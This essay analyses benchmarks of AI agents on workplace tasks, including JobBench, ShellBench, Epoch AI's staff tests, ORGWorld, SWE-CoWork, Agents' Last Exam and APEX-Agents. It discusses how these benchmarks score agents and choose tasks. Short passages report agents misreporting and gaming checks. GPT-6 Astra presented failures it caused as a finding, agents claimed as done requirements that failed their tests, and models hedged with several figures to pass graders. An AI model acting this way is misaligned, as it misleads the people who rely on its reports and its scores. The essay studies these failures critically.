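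The files contain several traps. All five cities in the water data are on the state's list of high-risk communities, but that list is based on newly poisoned children, old housing and income, not on lead in water. Connecticut's figures in the national data stop in 2019. The 2017 figure looks alarming because the data cover only 1,666 children that year. Of these, 5.6% had high lead levels, compared with 0.6% of nearly 20,000 children in 2018, and a careless reporter could base the whole story on that drop.

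These tasks are messier than GDPval's but still much tidier than real office work. They come with 3.9 files on average, few enough for an agent to read them all, and the reporter's prompt names the outside factsheet the agent will need. About half the files in the main set are public records, and the team created the rest.

The sketched tasks had to pass an automated audit, a review by annotators and a trial with several agents. Li and colleagues kept a task only if more than 90% of its grading checks were each met in at least one of the agents' attempts. This helps remove impossible requirements, but it also removes any task in which many parts are beyond all current agents. JobBench therefore cannot show which unwanted duties are entirely beyond agents, though those duties would be the most informative for estimating the limit of what agents can do.

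### What a score of 45.9% means

Each task has several checks with different weights, and each check combines a few yes-or-no criteria. An agent earns a check's weight only if it meets every criterion in it. Its score on a task is

s = Σ wᵣzᵣ / Σ wᵣ

where wᵣ is the weight of a check and zᵣ is 1 if the agent passes it and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score is the average over tasks. It is not the share of tasks completed, and an agent could score 45% without finishing a single task.

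An agent can also meet most of the criteria and still get a low score. In the published examples, most checks combine three to five criteria. If an agent met each criterion 82% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass a check with four criteria about 45% of the time (0.82⁴). But an agent that misreads a file will probably miss several related criteria, so the best agents probably meet fewer than 82% of the criteria.

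Another AI model, Grok 4.1 Fast, grades the agents' work. When Li and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge instead, the scores differed by at most 0.7 points. This agreement does not show that a newspaper editor would give similar grades, but many criteria require little subjective judgment, such as whether the work reports that lead levels in Waterbury rose by about 31.6%.

The paper reports results for 36 combinations of model and scaffold on the main set. These are five of the best:

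| Model and scaffold | Overall | Management | Arts and media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 45.9% | 38.8% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex CLI | 42.7% | 30.5% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4, Codex CLI | 38.9% | 23.5% | 51.8% |
| Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 36.9% | 30.7% | 54.9% |
| GPT-5.2, Codex CLI | 34.3% | 26.7% | 45.7% |

Li and colleagues break down the scores by occupation and difficulty but do not sort the agents' errors by type. All five of these agents score lowest on management tasks and highest on arts and media tasks, but those groups contain only eight and five tasks. Scores for single occupations are even less certain. On the JobBench website, GPT-5.2 scores 88% for human resources specialists and the newer GPT-5.4 scores 56%, both based on one task. The results for supply chain managers are more informative, since none of the 18 models listed there scored above 17% on the two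 tasks.

In the trial with pooled attempts, agents passed 95.4% of the checks at least once, while the best agent scored 45.9%. Such a gap can arise when agents can do each part of a task but rarely get every part right in one run. For instance, an agent that passes a check 30% of the time has a 97% chance of passing it at least once in ten attempts. Someone delegating the work sees one attempt and may not be able to tell which parts are wrong.

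The main results are now several model generations old. Meta announced that its Muse Spark 1.1 had the top score, according to *JobBench rankings provided by Radha Poovendran*, a news item from ACTION, the research institute of one of the benchmark's creators. The technology site Tenten notes that Meta's later comparison for Muse Spark 1.3 put Claude Opus 5 ahead. The 45.9% result dates from spring 2026, so it is not an estimate of what agents can do now.

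### How much of the gap comes from workers' wishes

Li and colleagues contrast GPT-5.4's 38.9% on JobBench with its 83.0% on GDPval, and conclude that agents still fall short on the work experts most want to hand over. The JobBench score is a weighted share of checks passed, while the GDPval score is the rate of wins and ties against a professional, so the two are not on the same scale.

The easy set suggests that much of the gap is unrelated to what workers want. It covers the same 35 occupations and also draws its tasks from duties that workers would like to delegate, yet scores are 26 to 31 points higher, which would put GPT-5.4 at roughly 65% to 70%. Most of its shortfall on the main set thus seems to come from web searches, conflicting sources and extra deliverables, which the designers could also have added to a GDPval task.

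JobBench also has no comparison group, because it leaves out the duties people want to keep. To find out whether agents are worse at the duties people want to give away, researchers would have to test them on both kinds, with similar files and the same grading.

In WORKBank, Shao and colleagues found that workers were positive about automation for 46.1% of the tasks, even after thinking about job losses and how much they enjoyed the work. The main reason workers gave was to free up time for more valuable work, and attitudes varied by sector. Shao and colleagues also compared these preferences with experts' views of what agents could do, and found "critical mismatches". Workers may want to hand over a task that agents cannot yet do, or keep one that agents could do.

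Li and colleagues repeat part of this comparison using measured performance instead of expert opinion. They divide the 35 occupations at the median agent score and the median level of workers' desire to hand over tasks, which separates occupations where agents already do wanted work well from those where they don't. Startups and research papers concentrate on the second group, by about 1.6 to 1. The correlation between an occupation's score and the attention it gets is weak, at −0.15 for papers and −0.34 for startups. With 35 occupations, chance could easily produce the first figure, and the second is on the borderline of statistical significance. Some of these developers may be working on the right problems, or they may be pursuing profit, since startups lean towards lucrative fields such as financial management.

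### From a wish to a decision

A worker can rate a duty 4 out of 5 without ever delegating it. Rating takes little effort, whereas delegating means writing a brief, checking the result and taking the blame for mistakes. Workers may also have very different agents in mind. Someone who imagines a flawless assistant will want to delegate more than someone who remembers a chatbot inventing a source. WORKBank's ratings date from early 2025, before most of the agents in this comparison existed, and experience since then could have made workers more or less willing to delegate.

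Workers also rated only short descriptions of duties, and some JobBench tasks go well beyond those descriptions. The web administrator's task is based on the duty of monitoring systems for intrusions and reporting breaches, which workers rated 3.80. The agent has to reconstruct an attack from access logs, audit an old change request, rewrite the configuration of the web server and firewall, and write the incident report. An administrator might want to hand over log monitoring but not want an agent to change the firewall's configuration.

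Similarly, reporters want help with checking facts, but the agent in their task also develops the story's thesis. The lawyer's task is based on studying statutes and likely outcomes, but it also includes drafting a settlement counter-proposal. The JobBench team hopes that agents will leave people more time for "deciding, advocating, creating, and caring", yet developing a thesis and a negotiating position are clear examples of that work. A test closer to what workers said they want would stop once the facts were checked and leave the rest to the professional.

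Even workers who firmly want to hand over a task often do not get to decide. A law firm can forbid staff to upload client files, and a client can insist on a human designer. Employers may also hand over work that their staff would rather keep, or apply their own standard, as Epoch AI did in its tests on its staff's work. JobBench is better evidence of what workers would welcome than of what organisations will do. Li and colleagues advise against using it to decide whether AI can replace workers or operate without supervision.

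### Starting from what people already ask for

Requests to real agents avoid some of these problems because the sender has tried to hand over a task, not just said they want to. A log can record millions of such requests.

For *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) started with about 10.5 million requests that users had made to personal assistants and agreed to share. They automatically grouped similar requests and took the 250 largest groups. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, read 100 requests from each group, rejected 17 groups as incoherent and wrote a short scenario for each of the other 233. Developers then built 100 tasks from these scenarios, each with a simulated computer containing files. The tasks graded by rubric have a median of 188 files, far more than in JobBench.

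ShellBench's tasks are new, but modelled on common requests. Reviewers considered difficulty when deciding which tasks to accept, and each task counts equally in the score, however many requests it is based on. The score therefore does not estimate the share of users' requests that an agent can complete.

In results published in December 2026, the best agents were GPT-6 Astra, which passed an average of 62.5% of attempts across five scaffolds, and Claude Fable 5.2, which averaged 61.9%. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion, including safety criteria such as not revealing private information.

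In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant that a group can reach, afford and eat at. A saved listing shows one restaurant as open, but an email mentions a private event there that evening. Another restaurant has a table free only at a distant branch. Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts (98%) but passed in only 220 (26%). In 518 attempts, their only fault was not naming the files behind the decision, which the request had asked for but which wouldn't matter to most people choosing a restaurant. Criteria about naming sources appear in 77 of the 100 tasks, so some failures in other tasks may be just as harmless, though a missing source could matter a lot in a task about a disputed bill.

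RealReplicaBench does something similar for online trade. According to the Chinese blogger 数字生命卡兹克 in *说一个反常识的真相，Agent如今在真实工作场景的成功率依然很低*, a team at Alibaba's international marketplace built it from the records of its own agent, Accio Work. The team reduced 1.6 million conversations to 200,000 workflows, picked about 2,000 with high commercial value, and kept 107 that it could reproduce and grade reliably.

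In one of these tasks, a purchasing manager returns from a few days away to about 300 emails. The agent has to piece together the requirements for a laptop stand from ten of them, including a change to the quantity. It then has to find the cheapest qualifying supplier among 20, some of which write from several addresses. It also has to flag three suspicious requests to change bank details, draft a reply and schedule a meeting. A program runs 23 groups of checks on the mailbox, calendar and summary file, and a single error means a score of zero. Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 65 of the 107 tasks (60.75%) in a general-purpose scaffold. With Accio's own scaffold, the number of models above 50% rose from two to six.

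Wider usage data can show which kinds of request are common. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts samples of conversations with Claude by the O\*NET tasks they resemble. Koc and colleagues cite a study that found a growing share of consumers' ChatGPT messages were for non-work tasks, and a report by Meta that shopping is the most common use of its assistant Muse. Such counts are good evidence of what people want help with, but weaker evidence of what work they hand over. In a conversation about a contract, a lawyer might be handing over a review or a student might be asking what a clause means, and the log may not show whether anyone used the answer.

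### Why request logs lag behind ability

People mostly ask agents for things they expect to work, so a benchmark based on their requests will contain few of the tasks agents do badly. Shao and colleagues reject usage data as a way to look ahead across the whole workforce for a similar reason.

The filters narrow the range of tasks further. ShellBench's designers kept only the largest groups of requests, so new uses of agents, which start out rare, are likely to be left out. They also asked users not to disclose private information, which probably reduced the number of requests about health or money. The RealReplicaBench team kept roughly one in twenty of its valuable workflows after checking for reproducibility and clear results. Work that depends on a supplier's reply next week is hard to reproduce. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents, points out that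 some responsibilities continue after the agent has delivered something. People may be happiest to hand over these kinds of work permanently.

Consider a group of people who each month have 900 documents to summarise and 600 refunds to claim from airlines and shops. An agent succeeds at 90% of summaries and 20% of refund claims. A claim takes a person 60 minutes, while briefing the agent and checking its work takes 20. If people do the claim themselves whenever the agent fails, the average time saved per attempt is

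60w − 20

minutes, where w is the agent's success rate. At 20%, they lose eight minutes per attempt, so nobody asks. A year later the agent succeeds half the time, which saves ten minutes per attempt, and everyone asks.

| | Today | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for summaries | 900 | 900 |
| Requests for refund claims | 0 | 600 |
| Score on a benchmark drawn from today's requests | 90% | 90% |
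| Score on a benchmark drawn from the current year's requests | 90% | 74% |
| Share of all 1,500 jobs the agent can do | 62% | 74% |

The fixed benchmark shows no progress because it contains no refund claims. The updated benchmark shows a decline, although the agent is no worse at anything and now saves people more time. Only the last row reflects the improvement, and calculating it requires knowing about the 600 claims before anyone asked an agent to handle them.

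Real users would change their habits more gradually, and they act on the success rate they believe the agent has. If everyone still believed it was 20%, the log would contain no refund claims even after the agent had become useful. That belief won't change until somebody tries the task, and a benchmark that included refund claims could prompt someone to try it.

A survey like WORKBank could have found the refund claims a year earlier if people had said they disliked them. But it would also miss some work, because it covers only duties that O\*NET already lists. Some work, such as comparing every invoice a company receives with the original contract, is so expensive that hardly anyone does it. It might become routine if agents made it cheap, but neither a list of current duties nor a log of current requests would include it.

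WORKBank and Anthropic's index both use O\*NET's tasks, so researchers can compare the two to find tasks that workers badly want to hand over but rarely give to an agent. Testing agents on a sample of these tasks would help show whether people hold back because agents fail at them, because employers forbid using agents, or because nobody has tried.

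## Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work

Epoch AI has tested more directly whether people could hand their work to agents. Its staff give agents tasks from their own jobs and judge whether they would accept the results from an employee. In November 2026, Hong tested six models this way, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met that standard. Two earlier rounds that year show how the method developed and what kinds of mistakes agents made.

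### Three tasks from one researcher's job

Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, ran the first round of tests in February. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), he says that benchmark designers choose tidy tasks with clear answers because benchmarks have to be quick and easy to run. He compares this to searching only under a streetlight. He was willing to give up some rigour to test messier work.

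Ho chose three tasks that Epoch AI's staff had done, mostly from his own work. He deliberately picked ones he thought would be hard for agents. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, and counted a result as a success only if he would use it himself. He also forecast when agents would succeed.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website of an economic model | Working site with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
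| Write a newsletter article from survey data | Readable, but too many small errors | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish a finished article on two websites | Main text copied to one site, footnotes made up | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Claude Opus 4.5's first draft of the article had no graphs and left out some of the survey questions. Ho gave it about 40 comments over two rounds of feedback. The revisions fixed some problems but introduced others, and he decided he would rather rewrite the article from scratch. A grader with a list of criteria would probably have given the draft a fair number of points, even though the draft saved Ho no time.

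Publishing an article takes Ho about two hours of tedious copying and formatting, much like the duties that workers in the JobBench survey wanted to hand over. Claude's browser extension couldn't copy the whole text at once, so it scrolled through the article one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, got further, but at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers. Ho was watching and could have stopped it, but a task hasn't really been delegated if someone has to watch the agent throughout.

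### Epoch Automation Reports

In October, Epoch AI turned this experiment into a benchmark called Epoch Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Six models got about as much context as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

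Epoch AI scored the results on rubrics listing what it would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely automate the task. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65%. They say that if an employee had submitted any of this work, Epoch AI would have rejected it or asked for revisions.

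An average of 65% doesn't mean that agents are 65% of the way to automating the work, because they may have met mostly the easier criteria. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into practical experiments. They generally did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment or learning a style from examples.

In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer who read only the conclusions might have missed this error. Catching it would have required checking how the experiment was set up, which takes much longer than noticing a cluttered graph, a fault that Epoch AI found in one of Fable 5.1's designs.

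Hong and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why AI's economic impact has grown more slowly than benchmark scores. If someone still has to find and fix every mistake, a model that goes from meeting 40% of the criteria to meeting 65% may not change who does the work. Once it passes the threshold for a task, people can hand over the whole task. This has already happened with one of Epoch AI's tasks, making a basic chart. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, so Epoch AI now partly automates this step in its daily work.

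The chart task is the best evidence of real delegation in these tests, but Epoch AI removed it from the benchmark. Adding a perfect score for it would raise an average of 65% over 11 tasks to only about 68%. Its removal has a bigger effect on the claim that no model met the standard on any task. If Epoch AI drops each task once a model can do it, that claim will stay true even as agents take over more of the staff's work. It would be useful to publish the number of dropped tasks alongside the average.

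### How close this comes to delegation

The Epoch AI staff who set these tasks know what the work is for, so Ho could ask whether he would publish the article. GDPval's graders instead choose between the agent's file and a professional's, and the Remote Labor Index's graders have to imagine what a reasonable client would accept. The agents in the October round also had to find their way around a new employee's workspace, whereas a GDPval task comes with only the files it needs.

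But Ho didn't need most of the work he requested. Epoch AI had already published the website and the article, so he lost nothing by saying he would not use the agent's version. Someone with a deadline and no finished version might have accepted a mediocre draft and repaired it.

In October, the models also got less help than employees usually do. They received no comments on their work, whereas Ho gave two rounds of comments on the article because he usually gets comments on his own drafts. A single attempt without help is a good test of whether Epoch AI could leave an agent alone, but employees rarely work that way, and an agent that falls short on the first attempt might succeed after a short conversation.

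### How high the standard is

Hong and colleagues' description of the October results groups work that Epoch AI would reject with work that it would send back for revision. The difference matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to delegate. Ho's own drafts go through revision, so he might also fail the standard if it were read strictly.

To find out, Epoch AI could have its staff do the same tasks in one attempt and score their work on the same rubrics, without telling the graders which work was human. In METR's similar blind review, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written fixes. If Epoch AI's staff met 85% of the criteria in one attempt, a model that met 65% would be much closer to them than it looks now.

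A blind comparison would also address a possible bias. The Epoch AI staff who judge whether the work is good enough know that they are testing whether AI could do their jobs. This might make them stricter about flaws in work that could replace their own. It could also make them more lenient, because a model's success would give an organisation that studies AI progress an interesting result to report.

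Many clients would probably accept work that Epoch AI would not, because its charts and reports appear in public under its name. Evidence from MIT suggests that the choice of standard matters a great deal. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, report early results from a project in which workers evaluate AI on more than 3,000 tasks. According to Fortune (2026), models from late 2025 scored a 7, which it describes as minimally sufficient, on roughly 65% of tasks. Their chance of reaching a 9, or "superior" quality, was never above 50%. (This 65% is a share of tasks, unlike Epoch AI's, which is a share of criteria.)

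Even if the standard is right for Epoch AI, 11 tasks is a small sample. Zero acceptable results in 11 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 24% on similar tasks. The tasks are also quite unusual, because few organisations need both original research on data centres and graphics in a house style, so an insurance office could get very different results. Ho makes the related point that his job includes much more than his three tasks. If agents learned to do all three, he would expect to spend his time on other things, such as asking good follow-up questions in a podcast interview.

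### What a general score predicts

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. Neither model met the employee standard, which shows that the best available model is not necessarily good enough for this work. The index ranks models against each other and has no threshold for usefulness to an employer.

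All six models failed in November, so their pass-or-fail results could not correlate with anything and do not show that the index fails to predict usefulness. The share of criteria that each model meets is more informative. In October, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by three points on the index (169 to 166), but the two were roughly tied on Epoch AI's tasks. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, generally trail the leaders and struggled even with well-defined tasks. The index may therefore separate strong models from weak ones without predicting which of two leading models would be more helpful.

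One reason is that a single number doesn't show what each model is good at. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the index by subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in maths but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. An organisation that mostly needs data tools would care little about the maths score. Benchmarks also probably give too little weight to taste in graphic design and judgment about experiments, because these are hard to grade automatically.

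Epoch AI could make the index more useful by recording the score of the first model to meet its standard on each task. It has one such score so far, for basic charts. Fable 5.1 could make them with a score of 166, though an earlier model might have managed it too. If similar tasks needed similar scores, the index would help predict when an organisation could hand over other work, but employers would have to keep testing their own tasks if the scores varied widely. The records would also have to allow for changes to the index, such as the new statistical method that Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists for 4 November.

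### A day's work in a simulated company

Employees often get new requests while they are busy with other tasks, need information from colleagues, and have to follow company rules. Epoch AI's tests cover little of this, but some researchers have built simulated companies to study it.

*TheAgentCompany* (2024) was an early example. It has 175 tasks in a made-up software company, where agents use a code repository, shared files and a chat program. The best result was from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which completed about 30% of the tasks in 2025 at roughly $4 per attempt, or $13 per completed task. These figures are now mostly out of date.

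Each task in *ORGWorld* is a whole nine-hour workday (Wong, 2026). Each of the 56 workdays takes place in a different simulated company with nine business systems and 15 simulated colleagues. The company handbook has 29 documents, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). The agent has to handle routine requests while leading a project across several departments. It also has to ask colleagues in time for the parts of the project that only they can do, and track their progress. New events during the day can change its priorities.

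Software checks whether the agent achieved the required outcomes on time and whether it did anything forbidden. An agent that misses one responsibility or breaks one rule fails the whole day. Fable 5.2 completed 39 of the 56 workdays (69.6%), and Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%. Thirteen of the 18 models scored below 20%.

This scoring rule exaggerates how much models differ on individual responsibilities. If a workday had ten independent responsibilities, a score of 69.6% would correspond to a success rate of about 96% on each, and a score of 19% to about 85%. But whole days may be what matters to an employer. Even Fable 5.2 would get through a five-day week without a failure only about 16% of the time if each day's outcome were independent of the others. How serious that is depends on whether the typical failure is a late reply or an unauthorised payment.

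Fable 5.2 completed most of ORGWorld's workdays but did not meet Epoch AI's standard. These results are consistent with agents being better at following procedures than at work that depends on judgment. ORGWorld's tasks had to have outcomes that software could check and rules that could be written in a handbook, but nobody can write such rules for deciding which experiment is worth running. The two tests used different scoring rules, so their results cannot show how much of the contrast is due to the work itself. ORGWorld's simulated companies also have no one who needs the work and could say whether they would use it.

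A benchmark can be hard to complete even when agents can consult colleagues. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) gives agents 101 programming assignments in a simulated organisation with 26 colleagues. Each assignment starts with a brief handover, and the agent has to collect the remaining requirements from colleagues and records. The two best models passed about 63% of the tests for new behaviour but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

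Xuan also tested giving agents all the requirements at the start. This raised the share of tests passed by about 16 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving, but the models completed no more assignments. OpenAI's experiment with shortened GDPval prompts had left open whether agents would do better if they could ask questions. Agents could ask questions in SWE-CoWork, and choosing the right person to ask was not the main difficulty. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the colleague responsible but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Agents often failed to follow up when someone put off answering.

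Agents were also unreliable judges of their own progress, as 31% of the requirements they reported as completed failed their tests. Managers usually rely on such reports to decide what to check, so errors like these make delegation more work even when most of the output is sound.

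## Agents' Last Exam and APEX-Agents: tasks chosen to be hard

Benchmarks such as GDPval can approach saturation within months, so some designers look for tasks that leading agents still fail. Two benchmarks from 2026 do this in different ways. A group led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built Agents' Last Exam from experts' past projects and put the tasks that were hardest for agents in a separate tier. Mercor, a company that recruits experts and sells AI training data, built APEX-Agents, whose task writers revised their tasks after seeing agents' answers.

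When Agents' Last Exam and APEX-Agents launched, the best agents passed about a quarter of the tasks on each. Today's best agents pass 46% on one benchmark and 82% on the other.

### Projects that experts had already finished

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) began with the US government's list of 867 occupations. A language model selected the 117 whose work can be done at a computer and whose results can be checked. The team grouped the work of these occupations into 51 fields and added four newer fields that the list doesn't cover yet. The 55 fields range from animation to protein design.

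More than 250 experts then uploaded projects that had once taken them days or weeks. Each expert described the request, supplied the files, named the software and specified how to check the result. Reviewers accepted the proposals or sent them back. Engineers turned each accepted proposal into a working computer environment. Finally, a committee of experts checked that the reference solution was right and that the agent had enough information to reach it. The collection now has 960 types of task, some in several versions, for a total of 1,490 tasks.

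In one task, the agent must simulate molten plastic filling a mould. It gets a project in the engineering program Moldex3D and a list of settings, runs the simulation, and saves the resulting pressures, forces, times and weights in a file. A grading program compares each number with a hidden reference and allows an error of 1%. Claude Opus 4.7 navigated the software but estimated some of the numbers instead of reading them from a finished simulation, and scored 0.48 out of 1. Engineers run such simulations to decide how to build a mould, but the task doesn't include that decision.

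Code alone grades 93.2% of the task types. For most of the others, a language model answers narrow yes-or-no questions about an image or video. If a proposed task can only be graded by asking a model whether the result looks right, the team sends it back to be reworked until it has a measurable result. This approach makes grading much cheaper than the expert comparisons used in GDPval, but it favours projects with one correct result, or reduces a project to the part that has one.

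### What the tiers do to the score

One attempt at a task costs $3 to $10 on average, so the team divided the public tasks into three tiers to let testers run only some of them. The Near-Term tier contains tasks that leading agents can partly complete. Full-Spectrum has at least one task from each field. Last-Exam has the hardest tasks, on which, according to Sun and colleagues, most agents score zero. The best launch result came from GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's scaffold Codex:

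| Tier | Tasks | Passed in full | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 59 | 42.4% | 70.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 20.0% | 36.1% |
| Last-Exam | 35 | 8.6% | 13.8% |
| All | 149 | 26.2% | about 45% |

GPT-5.5 passed 3 of the 35 hardest tasks, and 9 of the 25 main combinations of model and scaffold passed none. In the October version of the paper, the average on this tier is below 1%. These figures are low partly because the team defined the tier as tasks that most agents fail.

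The mix of tiers also affects the overall score. The public set includes the entire Last-Exam tier, while the private tasks are more often Near-Term. Sun and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 had a higher pass rate on the full collection than on the public set. They don't give the two rates, but we can roughly estimate the effect for GPT-5.5 from the table. Without the hardest tier, it passed 36 of 114 tasks, or 32%. If the private tasks resemble a mix of the two easier tiers with more from Near-Term, its rate on the full collection would be between 32% and 42%, compared with the published 26%.

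Sun and colleagues attribute most failures to missing professional knowledge, but their breakdown of Opus 4.7's failures supports this less than they suggest. Gaps in professional knowledge account for 25% of the failures, while choosing a wrong strategy or giving up early accounts for 47%. A language model sorted the failures, under instructions to count a mistake as a knowledge gap if an expert would have avoided it.

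Snorkel AI, a data company that helps fund the benchmark, reports the newest scores in *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. In late November, Gemini 4 Carbon led, passing 45.9% of 122 public tasks with an average score of 77.4%. Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 each passed 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%.

Part of the increase since launch comes from the change of tasks. Opus 5.5 scores 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra 34.2% on the archived first version of Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, five and eight points lower than on version 1.1. The first version has 147 tasks and is close to the launch set, so the rise from 26.2% to 38.2% measures progress better than the rise to the version 1.1 score. In a talk that Snorkel AI published, a team member said the benchmark should have been called "Agent's First Exam".

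### Simulated projects in banking, consulting and law

APEX-Agents covers only three kinds of work, but in more depth. (Mercor's APEX-SWE, which tests software engineering, is a separate benchmark.) In their launch post, *Introducing APEX-Agents*, Foody, Vidgen and Nitski (2026) ask whether agents can deliver client-ready work, and note that the information needed at work is messy and scattered across documents and chats.

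To recreate this mess, Mercor had teams of professionals act out whole projects. In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) describe 33 of these projects, which they call worlds. In one, consultants plan a wellness company's international expansion. For five to ten days, team members played partners and analysts, one expert played the client, and everyone wrote emails, did research and produced slides and spreadsheets. The average world contains 166 files, so an agent has to work out which ones matter, which GDPval's prompts mostly do for it.

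The experts then wrote 480 tasks, 160 for each profession. In one, the agent must calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places, using the share price from a valuation model in one file and the earnings from another. About 88% of the tasks require a written answer and the rest a new or edited file. Tasks have about four criteria on average, and an agent passes only if it meets all of them. The writers estimated that a professional would need 1.8 hours per task. When other experts did 96 of the tasks from scratch, they took 1.4 hours on average.

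While writing a task, an expert could run it on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro and revise it after seeing the output. Vidgen and colleagues call this iterating adversarially. They don't say how many tasks the experts revised, or how much harder the revisions made those tasks.

In the January results, Gemini 3 Flash led with 24.0%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 23.0%. The best score had reached 30% by February, when Brand and Burnham reviewed the benchmark. LLM Stats' *APEX-Agents* lists an undated score of 33.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

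In July, Mercor noticed that models were gaining points by hedging. If a criterion only checks whether an answer contains the right figure, an agent can pass by giving several figures. Mercor (2026) stopped rewarding such answers in version 1.1 of APEX-Agents, released in September, and also revised the task descriptions and tools. Claude Fable 5.1 then led the new version with 68.6%. Mercor's later leaderboard lists Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%.

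These scores aren't directly comparable with the January ones. Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* has 240 tasks, half as many as the original. According to *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), the leaderboard's scores are also hard to compare with other researchers' results because it runs models at maximum reasoning effort with the latest tools. Training may also explain part of the rise. The January release included all 480 tasks with their grading criteria and reference answers, although Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* now describes the full task set as private. The same page advertises more than 50,000 other tasks from the same network of experts. If AI companies train on these tasks, their models may improve faster on APEX-Agents than on professional work in general.

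### How selecting failures lowers a score

A simple example shows how much selection can do. Take a pool of 1,000 tasks. A model has a 90% chance of solving each task in one half and a 10% chance of solving each task in the other, so its expected score is 50%. The designer runs the model once and keeps only the tasks it fails. On average, these are 50 from the easier half and 450 from the harder half. On a new run, the model's expected score is

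(50 × 0.9 + 450 × 0.1) / 500 = 18%

The model is exactly as capable as before. The score dropped because the designer removed most of the tasks that the model does well.

In general, if m is the average success rate over the pool and V is the variance of the success rate between tasks, the expected score after this kind of filtering is

m − V / (1 − m)

Here m is 0.5 and V is 0.16, which again gives 18%. If every task were equally hard for the model, V would be zero and filtering would not change its score, because the failures would be due to chance. The score drops further when the model's success depends more on the task.

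Vidgen and colleagues ran each agent eight times on every APEX-Agents task. GPT-5.2 passed 40% of the tasks at least once and 11% all eight times, so it passed some runs and failed others on 29% of the tasks. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that an agent can't do a task.

Filtering can also exaggerate progress. Suppose a later model solves the easier half of the original pool 95% of the time and the harder half 50% of the time. Its score on the full pool is 72.5%, which is 22.5 percentage points higher than the first model's. On the filtered set it scores 54.5%, which is 36.5 points higher. Someone who saw only the filtered results would underestimate the first model and overestimate how much the later one improved on it.

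### Why the models used in the filtering lose most

Filtering removes tasks that one particular model is good at, so another model's score falls only to the extent that it is good at the same tasks. The next table adds three models to the example. Each also scores 50% on the full pool, solving half of the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time.

| Model | Full pool | After filtering on the first model's failures |
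|---|---|---|
| First model | 50% | 18% |
| Finds the same tasks easy | 50% | 18% |
| Finds 70% of the same tasks easy | 50% | 37% |
| Strengths unrelated to the first model's | 50% | 50% |

A reader of the filtered results would rank the last model far above the first, though the two do equally well on the original pool. A model similar to the first, such as a slightly updated version of it, would lose almost as many points as the first. If the designer published the first model's results from the original run instead of running it again, it would score zero.

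The January results for APEX-Agents fit this pattern only loosely. The three models available to the writers scored almost the same, between 18.3% and 18.4%. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which weren't in that group, scored about five points higher. Gemini 3 Flash is smaller and cheaper than Gemini 3 Pro, so its higher score probably has some explanation.

The gap between the two groups could have other causes. Flash used about eight times as many tokens as Pro, and GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5. Flash also graded all the models' answers, although it wrongly accepted only one of its own in a check of 84 criteria. Two results don't fit the pattern. Grok 4 scored only 15.2% despite being outside the group, and GPT-5 was in the group but tied for the best score on banking tasks. Mercor could measure the effect of the revisions by running all these models on the first drafts of the tasks. If the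 gap were smaller there, the revisions would be responsible for the difference.

### The case for hard tasks

The main argument for hard tasks is that they delay saturation. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) examines saturation in operations research, where a model has to turn a business problem into equations and code. Three leading models scored between 83% and 99% on several widely used benchmarks.

Test theory gives a reason to prefer tasks of a certain difficulty. In its simplest standard model, the amount of information that one task provides about an agent's ability is proportional to

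p(1 − p)

where p is the agent's chance of success. This is highest at 50%. A task that an agent passes 97% of the time provides only about a ninth as much, so it takes roughly nine such tasks to learn as much as from one at 50%. The same is true of a task that it passes 3% of the time. To compare the best current agents, a designer therefore needs tasks that they pass some of the time, a band of difficulty that moves upward as agents improve.

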